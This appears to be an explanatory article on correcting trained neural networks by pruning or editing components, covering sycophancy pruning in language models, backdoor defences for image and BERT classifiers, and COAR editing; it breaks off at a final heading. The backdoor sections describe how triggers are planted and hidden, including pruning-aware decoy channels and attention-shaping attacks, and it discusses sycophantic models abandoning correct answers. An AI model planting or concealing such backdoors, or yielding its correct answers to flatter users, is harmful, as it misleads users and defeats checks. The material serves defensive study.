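# Correcting trained neural networks by pruning or editing individual components with little data

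## What it means to correct a trained network by removing or editing parts

Correcting a trained neural network by pruning or editing means stopping one unwanted behaviour by changing only a few of the network's internal parts. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error (gradient descent). Trained networks sometimes do things their owners do not want. For example, an image classifier may respond to a hidden trigger that an attacker planted in its training data, and a language model may write insults or recite private text. The usual remedy is more training, which requires data and computing time and can change other behaviours. Pruning and editing instead rely on the assumption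 that a few parts of the network are mostly responsible for the unwanted behaviour. Finding those parts is called localisation.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part is a single weight. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is its activation. In convolutional networks, which process images, the comparable unit is the channel. A small grid of weights slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a channel produces a map of activations that are high wherever the image contains a certain pattern. Removing the channel sets every activation in its map to zero.

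Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of language models, write the work of one layer as two additions:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

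x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running sum is called the residual stream. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and adds information from the relevant ones to the current token's vector. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Its neurons have input weights, which determine when they activate, and output weights, which determine what they add to the stream. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers.

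A component is any part of a network that someone can remove or edit on its own, such as a weight, neuron, channel, head or layer. Removing one from a transformer is technically easy because the model adds component outputs together, and it can still compute the sum without one of them. But the results may no longer be sensible, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and removing it then damages other abilities too.

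### From examples to an edit

Correcting a network this way starts with target examples, on which the network shows the unwanted behaviour, and reference examples, which represent the behaviour to keep. One then scores every component's importance on each set, decides how many components to change, changes them, and tests both the unwanted behaviour and everything else the network should do.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give a recent example of the whole sequence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, which studies models that give up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. They took questions that a model answered correctly, added a wrong suggestion or an expression of doubt from the user, and kept 512 cases in which the model abandoned its correct answer. Their reference set consisted of neutral factual questions and general instructions. They scored the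 weights on both sets, then changed 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million of those eligible.

They tested the result on new questions, new wordings and standard benchmarks, and compared it with a random control that used the same number of similarly sized weights, drawn at random from the same matrices. Without such a control, nobody can tell whether the choice of components mattered or whether any damage of that extent would have had the same effect. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) uses the same kind of control for neurons, with random selections that match the real edit layer by layer.

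Pruning reduced sycophancy and barely changed benchmark scores. But the pruned models also accepted fewer correct answers from reliable sources. Neither example set covered this ability, and only a separate test revealed the loss, so a reference set may protect little beyond the abilities it represents.

In symbols, let cₖ be the output of component k (or its value, if it is a single weight) and let mₖ be a mask that equals 1 for a component that stays and 0 for one that goes:

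c′ₖ = mₖ × cₖ

If sₖ(x) is the importance score of component k on input x, its average over the n target examples is

Tₖ = (1/n) × Σ sₖ(x)

and Rₖ is the same average over the reference examples. A simple contrast between the two is

Dₖ = Tₖ − Rₖ

Pruning removes the components with the largest Dₖ by setting their mₖ to 0. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, subtract in the opposite order and remove the components with the lowest values, which are the same ones.

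Four neurons are enough to show why the contrast matters.

| Neuron | Target score | Reference score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Ranking by target score alone removes neuron 1, which contributes to the unwanted behaviour but contributes almost as much to everything else. Ranking by the difference removes neuron 2, which is nearly as important as neuron 1 on the target examples but hardly matters on the reference examples.

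*Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) uses the ratio in the last column, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Here the ratio agrees with the difference, but it doesn't always. A fifth neuron with scores of 0.02 and 0.001 would have a ratio of 20 and be removed first, although removing it would change almost nothing. The difference can also mislead. If neuron 1 had a target score of 1.7, its difference would be 0.9 and it would be removed even though it is useful. Shapira and colleagues prevent this by first exempting the weights with the highest reference scores, then ranking the rest by target score alone.

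Researchers usually choose how many components to change by trial and error. Hatefi and colleagues found that pruning very little barely changed the behaviour, while pruning a lot seriously harmed general performance. Pochinkov and Schoots remove 2% of the neurons at a time and recompute the scores after each step, partly because one part of a network sometimes takes over the function of another that has been removed. They suggest stopping once accuracy on the reference data has fallen by a chosen maximum amount.

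### What takes the place of a removed component

Ablation replaces a component's output while the network runs. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of inputs. Pruning makes the change permanent by setting weights to zero. To delete a feed-forward neuron, Pochinkov and Schoots zero its input weights, output weights and biases (constants that a network adds to its sums). A weight edit is also permanent, but it sets the chosen weights to new, nonzero values.

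Setting a neuron's activation to zero, known as zero ablation, can harm a network even when the neuron carries almost no information. If the activation stays close to 5 whatever the input, the later layers developed during training with that 5 always present, and they may go wrong without it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a reason of this kind for treating zero ablation as the more aggressive choice. In that paper, maintaining good performance with zero ablation required keeping more components.

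In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of harm from ablation. It deletes information that later parts of the network need, and it may also insert a misleading value, which they call spoofing. To estimate the harm from deletion alone, they replaced each component's output with the constant that does the least harm. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2-small, an early and small language model, the median component's loss with this constant was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. Most of the harm measured by zeroing those components therefore came from the inserted zero rather than the deleted information. These results are for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Zero is a less unusual value for single feed-forward neurons, since their activations cluster around it.

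### Kinds of importance score

The important measurement is how the network's behaviour changes when a component is removed. *Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988), an early source of this approach, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Later authors call such measurements causal attribution, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as the gold standard for localisation. They are slow because the network must be run on every example again for each component. The model in *Scalpel and Brush* has 250,880 feed-forward neurons, and the paper's scores come from 150 problems, so removing the neurons one at a time would take more than 37 million runs.

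Gradients offer a short cut. Mozer and Smolensky imagined a gate α on each unit, equal to 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is absent. The slope of the error E at α = 1 is available for all units at once from the same backward calculation that training uses. If the error followed a straight line from there to α = 0, then

E(0) − E(1) ≈ −dE/dα

Since the gate multiplies the unit's activation a, the right-hand side equals −a × dE/da. *Scalpel and Brush* scores neurons with this expression, summed over the tokens of an answer. Shapira and colleagues score individual weights with its counterpart, −w × dL/dw, where L is the loss on the sycophantic answer. This loss rises as the answer becomes less likely, so removing a weight with a high positive score should suppress the answer. On the reference examples, they average the absolute value of the predicted change, because a change in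 either direction is unwelcome.

The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly as α falls from 1 to 0, and it can be badly wrong when the error doesn't. If E = (α − 1)², the slope at α = 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but removal actually raises the error from 0 to 1. Mozer and Smolensky encountered this problem in a small network where one hidden unit handled fifteen of sixteen cases and another handled the single exception. With the usual squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029. With an error that grows in proportion to the mistake, the unit that handled the fifteen cases correctly ranked higher, at 1.49 against 0.17.

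In large models, gradient scores sometimes approximate the effect of removal well. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) compared these scores with the measured effect of removing whole "experts", the alternative feed-forward blocks that some language models choose between for each token. The correlation was 0.959 in the one model tested. This result provides little evidence about single neurons or rare behaviours, so it is sensible to use gradient scores to shortlist components and then measure the effect of removing them.

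Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Hatefi and colleagues favour, also works backwards from the output, but it divides each neuron's share of the output, called its relevance, among that neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.

Some scores take less compute because they need only forward passes. The simplest of these use activation size. Pochinkov and Schoots tried how often a neuron's activation is above zero, its mean absolute value, its root mean square and its standard deviation, and found the mean absolute value the most reliable. Such scores treat components with large activations as important, which can be wrong because a later layer may cancel a large activation.

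Multiplying weight by activation better estimates what a component passes on. A weight of 0.01 on an activation of 100 contributes as much to a sum as a weight of 1 on an activation of 1. Wanda, a widely used pruning method, scores weights this way. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) scores neurons by multiplying the squared length of each neuron's output weights by a statistic that depends on the example set.

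The size of a weight alone is a poor guide to whether it can be removed. When Hatefi and colleagues removed half of the weights in the linear layers of Llama-3-8B by size alone, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text) rose from 6.13 to 206.82. With Wanda, it rose to only 9.86. Wanda was slightly better overall at this kind of general compression, but relevance propagation was better at isolating the few weights behind a particular task, which matters more for correction.

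### Neighbouring methods and the limits of "training-free"

Most pruning research aims to compress a network, making it smaller or faster while keeping its behaviour the same. Compression removes the parts that matter least on general examples, whereas correction removes those that matter most for one behaviour. The two often use identical techniques. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), a compression paper, places temporary masks on attention outputs during scoring, then permanently sets weights to zero, as a correction method might. Pochinkov and Schoots describe their aim as "separability rather than sparsity per se".

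Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on the weights with new examples. Some methods update only a few neurons or layers chosen by localisation, but this is still training. Steering changes activations each time the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. A common method averages the residual stream over examples with a behaviour and over examples without it, then adds a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the residual stream. An operator can turn steering off at any time. A pruned model needs no extra operation at run time, and every copy of it includes the correction.

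A training-free method does not use gradient descent to update the model's weights. It can still compute gradients to score components, because scoring does not change any weights. Skeletonization is not training-free, since Mozer and Smolensky retrained the network between removals.

Some methods fall between training and training-free editing because they keep the weights fixed while optimising something else. Node Pruning, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares with its own method, learns a mask by varying its entries in a search that rewards both good performance and few active components. Li and Janson also use gradient descent to find their least harmful constants. Some methods for correcting facts first optimise a target vector, the output a layer should produce for a given subject, and then directly compute the weight change that produces it. All these procedures still need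 a learning objective and a stopping rule, and they can overfit a small example set, so being "training-free" is less of an advantage for them than for a method that scores components once and removes some.

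## Hidden triggers in image classifiers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels to one chosen class. The network learns from these poisoned images to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. It still classifies images without the trigger correctly, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor.

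Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, planted such a backdoor in a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Using BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, they put a 3 × 3 checkerboard in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images from the nine classes other than planes, and relabelled those images as planes. The trained network classified 93.73% of ordinary test images correctly. With the checkerboard added, it classified 99.97% of the test images from the other nine classes as planes. The share of triggered images that a network assigns to the attacker's class is called the attack success rate.

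Later attacks hide the trigger better. Some mix a faint noise pattern into the whole image, and others generate a different trigger for every image. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the chosen class, so nobody can find the poisoned images by looking for wrong labels.

The defender has the finished network and a few clean images, but does not know the trigger. In the previous section's terms, the defender has reference examples but no target examples, so cannot compute the difference Dₖ. Pruning defences therefore need another sign that a channel belongs to the backdoor. Researchers have tried inactivity on clean images, sensitivity to small changes in the weights, and unusually large weights.

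### Fine-Pruning

The method in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) is based on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that are almost inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. They then remove channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by a chosen amount. Finally, they fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

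The method was tested on three backdoored networks. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A network for spoken digits, which treats recordings as images of their frequencies, gave the wrong digit when a recording contained a certain noise. A traffic sign detector misread any sign with a Post-it note on it.

Pruning went through roughly the same phases each time. It first removed channels that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed channels that responded only to the trigger, and the attack collapsed. After that, clean accuracy began to fall and the defender stopped. The attack collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels had been removed. The edit is this large because the defender cannot distinguish idle channels from those that respond only to the trigger, and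 so has to remove both.

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent. For pruning alone, Liu and colleagues stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77.0 | 13 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

With both steps, clean accuracy stayed the same for faces, fell by 0.2 points for digits and rose by 2.4 points for traffic signs. The traffic sign attack counts any wrong answer as a success, which makes it harder to stop. Liu and colleagues do not say how many clean inputs they used.

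Pruning alone looks fairly good in this table, but Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects it can defeat it. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its silent channels, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the channels that recognise ordinary inputs also carry the backdoor. The attacker then puts the silent channels back, with biases low enough to keep them silent. A defender who prunes the least active channels removes only these restored ones. Against this attack on the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning had any effect on the backdoor. For spoken digits, cutting the attack's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%.

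Fine-tuning helps because the shared channels are active on clean inputs, so training on those inputs changes their weights and can overwrite the backdoor. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the pruning-aware attack's success rate to 0% on faces and digits and to 36.6% on traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone is weak against an ordinary backdoor because a channel that outputs zero on every clean input has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent doesn't change its weights.

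Fine-Pruning relies on fine-tuning, so it requires training and a fair amount of data. After Wu and Wang applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with a noise trigger, the attack succeeded on 0.38% of triggered images with 5,000 clean images available, 65.39% with 500, and 99.95% with 50.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang looked for sensitive neurons instead of silent ones. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, kept every δ and ξ between −ε and ε, and searched for the values that most increased the loss on clean images. With these changes, backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean network did. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's class, although none contained a trigger.

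The proposed explanation is that a backdoor neuron outputs a value near zero on clean images, but a suitable perturbation of its weights and bias can raise that output. The rest of the network then reacts as if the trigger were present. The defender can therefore use the perturbation in place of the target examples they lack.

To decide which neurons to remove, they give each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and solve

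min over m of [ α × L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) × max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

L is the average loss on the clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's own value. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The second term is large if the worst perturbation still causes mistakes, so it favours masks that shut down sensitive neurons. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

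All masks start at 1. Each round takes one step that makes the perturbation more harmful and one step that improves the masks against it. After 2,000 rounds, the method sets the weights of neurons with a mask below 0.2 to zero and returns all the others to full strength. In networks that normalise each channel's output, equal changes to weight and bias would cancel, so Wu and Wang perturb the scale and shift of the normalisation instead. Gradient descent never changes the network's own weights, so the method is one of the mask-learning procedures, which fall between training and training-free editing.

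ResNet-18, the convolutional network in most of these experiments, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count. With so few masks to learn, the method needs few images. Using 500 clean images, 1% of the training set, they reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.59% to 1.15%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points. Using only 50 images mainly harmed clean accuracy, which fell by about 6.5 points, while the attacks still succeeded only 2.08% of the time on average.

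Wu and Wang also tested the method without the perturbation, learning the masks with the first term alone. None of these masks came close to zero. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons by these masks stopped the attack, but it also removed neurons needed for the ordinary task, and accuracy dropped sharply. With the perturbation included, accuracy stayed fairly high at the same amount of pruning.

The search can also be too strong. Against a noise trigger, with ε = 0.4 and one perturbation step per round, the method removed 233 neurons and reduced the attack success rate to 0.46%. With ten steps per round, it removed 296 neurons, but the attack still succeeded 31.34% of the time because too many ordinary neurons appeared sensitive. Clean accuracy was higher with ten steps, so a defender without the trigger would not notice the failure. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor in a network,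 tuning the settings on that network, and then reusing them. In their tests, the best range for α was similar across attacks.

### Pruning without any images

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, score channels from the weights alone. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. A trigger is a small change to the image that completely changes the answer, so some channels presumably amplify it strongly.

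Computing the exact constant for a channel is hard, but an upper bound is easy. If F is the function from the image to channel k in layer l, then

Lip(F) ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁)

The spectral norm σ(W) is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. A change in the image passes through l − 1 layers before it reaches a channel in layer l, and each layer can enlarge the change by at most the σ of its weight matrix. ReLU, the non-linear function between layers, turns negative values into zero and never enlarges a change. The last factor in the bound is the length of the channel's weight vector wₖ.

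All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so only their own weights matter when they are compared with each other. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues arrange the weights as a matrix with one row per input channel and take its spectral norm, σₖ. This is an approximation, because the true matrix of a convolution is much larger. They remove the channel if

σₖ > μ + u × s

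where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these norms within the layer and u is a number that the defender chooses. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 63 have a norm of 1 and one has a norm of 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation 0.25. With u = 3 the threshold is 1.78, and the rule removes the one unusual channel.

Zheng and colleagues found evidence that such channels belong to the backdoor by measuring how much each channel's activation in a BadNets network changed when they added the trigger. Most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high bounds. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't make this measurement but can calculate the bounds from the weights.

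On CIFAR-10, a correction that used no images cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, attack success fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy fell by 1.04 points. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

The method's weak point is the choice of u, because the best value varies between networks. Zheng and colleagues used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on other networks, although values between 3 and 4 generally did reasonably well. The range of values that removed the backdoor without harming accuracy was narrowest for the clean-label attack. Someone with no images cannot tell where that range lies, so in practice a few clean images would still be useful for checking that the pruned network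 works.

### Comparisons and adaptive attacks

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) train a copy of the network to make mistakes on 500 clean images until it does little better than guessing. This mostly destroys the neurons that recognise ordinary features, and the copy tends to put every image in the attacker's class, which reveals that class. They then restore the copy's accuracy on the same images by adjusting only one mask value per filter (the weights that produce a channel). Filters that carry the backdoor end up with mask values near zero, and Li and colleagues prune these filters from the original network.

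In one BadNets network, removing 41 neurons cut attack success from 100% to 0.20% with no significant loss of accuracy. The method did better than Adversarial Neuron Pruning against nine of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and all five on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Li and colleagues found that Adversarial Neuron Pruning failed on advanced attacks in which the attacker controls both the training procedure and the data. Such attacks are a realistic threat to anyone who downloads a finished model, but most of the attacks in Wu and Wang's paper were not of this kind.

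These rankings all come from researchers testing their own method against older ones. Two of the papers include the same older methods, so readers can see how far their results agree. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded after each defence in tests by Wu and Wang (2021) and by Zheng and colleagues (2022). Both used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images.

| Attack | Fine-Pruning, 2021 | Fine-Pruning, 2022 | Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 2021 | Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 2022 |
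|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pattern | 5.34 | 2.97 | 0.45 | 5.40 |
| Blended noise | 65.39 | 3.24 | 0.46 | 5.03 |
| Clean-label | 3.40 | 93.21 | 3.98 | 11.76 |
| Different trigger per image | 20.73 | 21.33 | 0.88 | 10.61 |

The Fine-Pruning results for the blended noise and clean-label attacks are almost the reverse of each other. Zheng and colleagues may have swapped two entries, because they write that Fine-Pruning did best against the clean-label attack, which contradicts their result of 93.21%. Their results for Adversarial Neuron Pruning against the corner pattern and the per-image trigger are also identical to those for another defence, which looks like a copying error.

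Even without the doubtful entries, Adversarial Neuron Pruning did worse in its competitors' tests than in Wu and Wang's own. After pruning, the blended-noise attack still succeeded 5.03% of the time, against 0.46% in Wu and Wang's tests, and the clean-label attack 11.76%, against 3.98%. Zheng and colleagues also tried a version of BadNets that shifts every class to the next one, and it still succeeded 86.22% of the time. Details of the attacks may explain part of the gap, but a defender does not control them.

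Similar evidence comes from *SoK*, a large independent review in which Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on a representative selection. Performance on easy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones, and some defences did substantially worse than their published results when the data were harder or the attacks stealthier. More than 73% of the defences reviewed had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet benchmark. Very few papers covered attackers who know the defence.

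Such an attacker is the more serious problem, as the decoy channels of 2018 suggested. Fine-Pruning also failed against a newer attack in *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025), where it could not lower attack success without losing accuracy on clean inputs. Attack designers now test against many defences. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) evaluates a new attack against 17, including all four pruning methods described here.

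Each pruning method relies on a side effect of how current attacks train the network, but a backdoor can work without that side effect. For instance, the rule μ + u × s cannot detect a backdoor spread over many channels with ordinary norms. The pruning defences are therefore reasonable against careless or older attacks, but a low attack success rate on BadNets is weak evidence that a downloaded model is safe.

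### Triggers in language models

In text, a trigger can be a single word. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examines backdoored, or "trojaned", classifiers built on BERT, an early transformer. The classifiers judge whether a review is positive or negative. In one example, adding "entirely" to the start of a glowing film review changed the answer from positive to negative.

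Lyu and colleagues found that certain attention heads behave normally on clean text but direct most of their attention to the trigger word when it appears, regardless of the rest of the sentence. These heads were of three types: those that usually attend to words with a clear positive or negative meaning, those that usually attend to separators such as full stops and the markers at the ends of the text, and those that usually attend to other words.

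To find out whether the drifting heads cause the wrong answers, Lyu and colleagues removed them and measured accuracy on reviews containing the trigger. On IMDB film reviews, removing the drifting separator heads raised accuracy by 22.29 points. Removing the heads that normally attend to positive and negative words raised it by only 2.17 points, which surprised the researchers, though there were far fewer of these heads. Removing all three types together raised accuracy by 30.81 points on IMDB and by between 21.67 and 32.02 points on three other sets of reviews. Most of the effect came from the last three of the twelve layers.

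These gains are large, but they do not fully repair the network. Before pruning, the attacks succeeded on 96.82% of triggered IMDB reviews, so even the gain of 30.81 points would leave about two-thirds of them misclassified. Part of the gain might also come from general damage, because there are only two possible answers and a network reduced to guessing would be right half the time. Pruning randomly chosen heads for comparison would show how much of the improvement depends on the choice of heads. Lyu and colleagues also needed the real trigger to find the heads. They present the experiment as a way to study the cause of the behaviour and state that it is not a defence.

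They did use the same finding to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger. Their detector inserts thousands of neutral words into clean reviews and checks whether any of them attracts attention in this way. It distinguished trojaned models from clean ones with 94% to 97% accuracy. But attackers can also shape attention patterns. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes an attack that trains selected heads to focus on the trigger, which makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect.

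Pruning has had limited success so far as a defence for text classifiers. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of choosing what to remove from transformers that classify the sentiment of short film reviews. One of the attacks, HiddenKiller, uses a sentence structure as its trigger instead of a particular word. The best pruning method against it, which chose components by their gradients, still left 31.71% of triggered sentences with the wrong label, with clean accuracy at 91.61%. In the paper's other set of tests, the best method learned what to prune by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and left 28.11% with the wrong label, with clean accuracy at 92.83%. These results are for classifiers with a fixed set of labels, although the paper's title refers to large language models. A model that writes free text can respond to a trigger in many more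 ways, and good results on sentiment labels would not show that pruning had removed them all.

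## Wrong predictions and misleading cues in classifiers

A classifier can make errors even if nobody has attacked it. It may mistake a ballpoint pen for a keyboard, or rely on a cue that happened to appear with one class in its training data, such as a watermark found mainly on pictures of cartons. The owner is often better placed than someone looking for a hidden trigger, because they have at least one input on which the network fails. They can compare target examples with reference examples if they can estimate how much each component contributed to the network's output on each example.

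### Estimating what each component contributes

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, make this estimate by removing random groups of components, over and over. They call the method COAR, for "component attribution via regression". It needs a single number for how well the network does on an image, and for classifiers they use the margin:

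margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

The margin is positive when the network answers correctly and negative when it does not.

To score the components for one image, they draw a random 5% or 10% of them, set their weights to zero, run the network on the image and record the margin. They then restore the weights and draw again. Their main test network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, has 22,720 convolutional filters, and they made 100,000 draws for each image. For run i, let mᵢₖ be 1 if component k stayed and 0 if it went, and let fᵢ be the margin. A linear regression finds the constant b and the scores wₖ that minimise

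Σᵢ (b + Σₖ mᵢₖ × wₖ − fᵢ)²

The score wₖ estimates how much component k adds to the margin on that image. The predicted margin after any removal is b plus the sum of the remaining components' scores.

Removing components one at a time misses those that can stand in for each other, though it would be simpler. Suppose two filters both detect pens, and the margin is 2 if at least one of them is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing either filter alone leaves the margin at 2, so both would score zero. If each filter is instead missing from half of the runs, independently of the other, the regression gives each a score of 1. The advantage shrinks when smaller groups are removed. If each filter is missing from only 5% of the runs, its score is 0.1. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a related problem in language models, where later components adjust to a removal and hide part of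 its effect.

Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random removals of 5% of the ResNet-50's filters. The predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time and even less for gradient scores. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 for removals of 10%, the size used to fit the regression, and 0.68 for removals of 15%.

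Part of the remaining error comes from adding up the scores. In the example with two pen filters, the regression predicts a margin of 2.5 with both filters and 0.5 with neither, but the true values are 2 and 0. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that COAR's sums leave out the relationships between components.

### Choosing which components to remove

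For the editing step, COAR-EDIT, Shah and colleagues compute the scores separately for every target and reference example. They then compare the two groups with the statistic of a t-test, which divides a difference between averages by its uncertainty:

τₖ = (Tₖ − Rₖ) / √(V_T / n_T + V_R / n_R)

Tₖ and Rₖ are again the component's average scores, V_T and V_R are the variances of its scores within the two groups, and n_T and n_R are the numbers of examples in each group. The scores here measure how much a component helps the network reach the correct answer, so the components that do the most harm on the target examples have the most negative τₖ. Removing them should correct the target examples without affecting the others. To make a network worse on the target examples instead, one removes the components with the largest positive τₖ.

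The division favours components whose scores vary little within each group. For example, a component that averages −0.5 on ten target examples and 0 on ten reference examples has a τₖ of −11.2 if its scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, but only −1.1 if the standard deviation is 1. As with the ratio of scores, a component with a tiny but very regular difference can rank near the top.

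### Five kinds of edit

Shah and colleagues tried the method on five problems. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after each edit, with two datasets for neglected subgroups.

| Aim | Network | Components removed | Target + reference examples | Accuracy on target data | Accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one image | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3 of 22,720 | 1 + 50 | wrong → right | average margin unchanged |
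| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8 of 22,720 | 10 + 50 | 66 → 20 | overall accuracy preserved |
| Recognise waterbirds on land | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 10 + 10 | 64 → 83 | 87 overall, no loss |
| Recognise blond men | ResNet-50, CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 20 + 20 | 47 → 85 | 96 overall, a drop of 5 |
| Ignore a planted blue square | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25, about 1% | 10 + 10 | 37 → 84 | 89 without the square, within 1 point |
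| Ignore words placed on objects | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 of 82,944 | 25 + 25 | 51 → 89 | 95 without the words, no loss |

Two of the example counts are uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix differ. The main text lists 20 images per subgroup for Waterbirds and 15 pairs for CLIP, while the appendix lists the numbers shown here.

The single-image edit changed one answer from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues repeated the procedure for every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set and corrected each one, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. However, each repair started from the original network, so the result is little evidence about making hundreds of repairs in the same network. Overall accuracy also obscures some local damage. After the pen edit, the images whose margins rose or fell most showed pen-like objects, so a repair may cause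 new mistakes on images similar to the one it corrects.

The edited network was also worse, as intended, at recognising chain-link fences in sketches and in photographs with altered settings, while its average performance on these images hardly changed. Removing 15 filters had a similar effect on each of the classes folding chair, military uniform and revolver.

The Waterbirds and CelebA networks had learned misleading cues. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, waterbirds mostly appear on water, so the network used the background to classify the birds. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. Few of the men are blond, and a network trained to detect blond hair often failed to recognise it on men. Correcting the networks improved them about as much as specialised training methods did.

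The blue square is a backdoor trigger. Shah and colleagues used ten images with and without it, so the edit was easier than defending against an unknown trigger.

The last experiment used CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. A label reading "taxi" on a household object can make CLIP classify the object as a taxi. The examples used for the edit had computer-generated text, but the edit also raised accuracy on objects with real labels, from 54% to 86%. It must therefore have weakened more than the network's response to those particular images.

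General damage to the network probably doesn't explain these results. In separate tests on the ResNet-18, removing a random 1% of components lowered accuracy only slightly, and each edit removed about 1% or less. A random control for each edit would still be stronger evidence.

### The cost of using few examples

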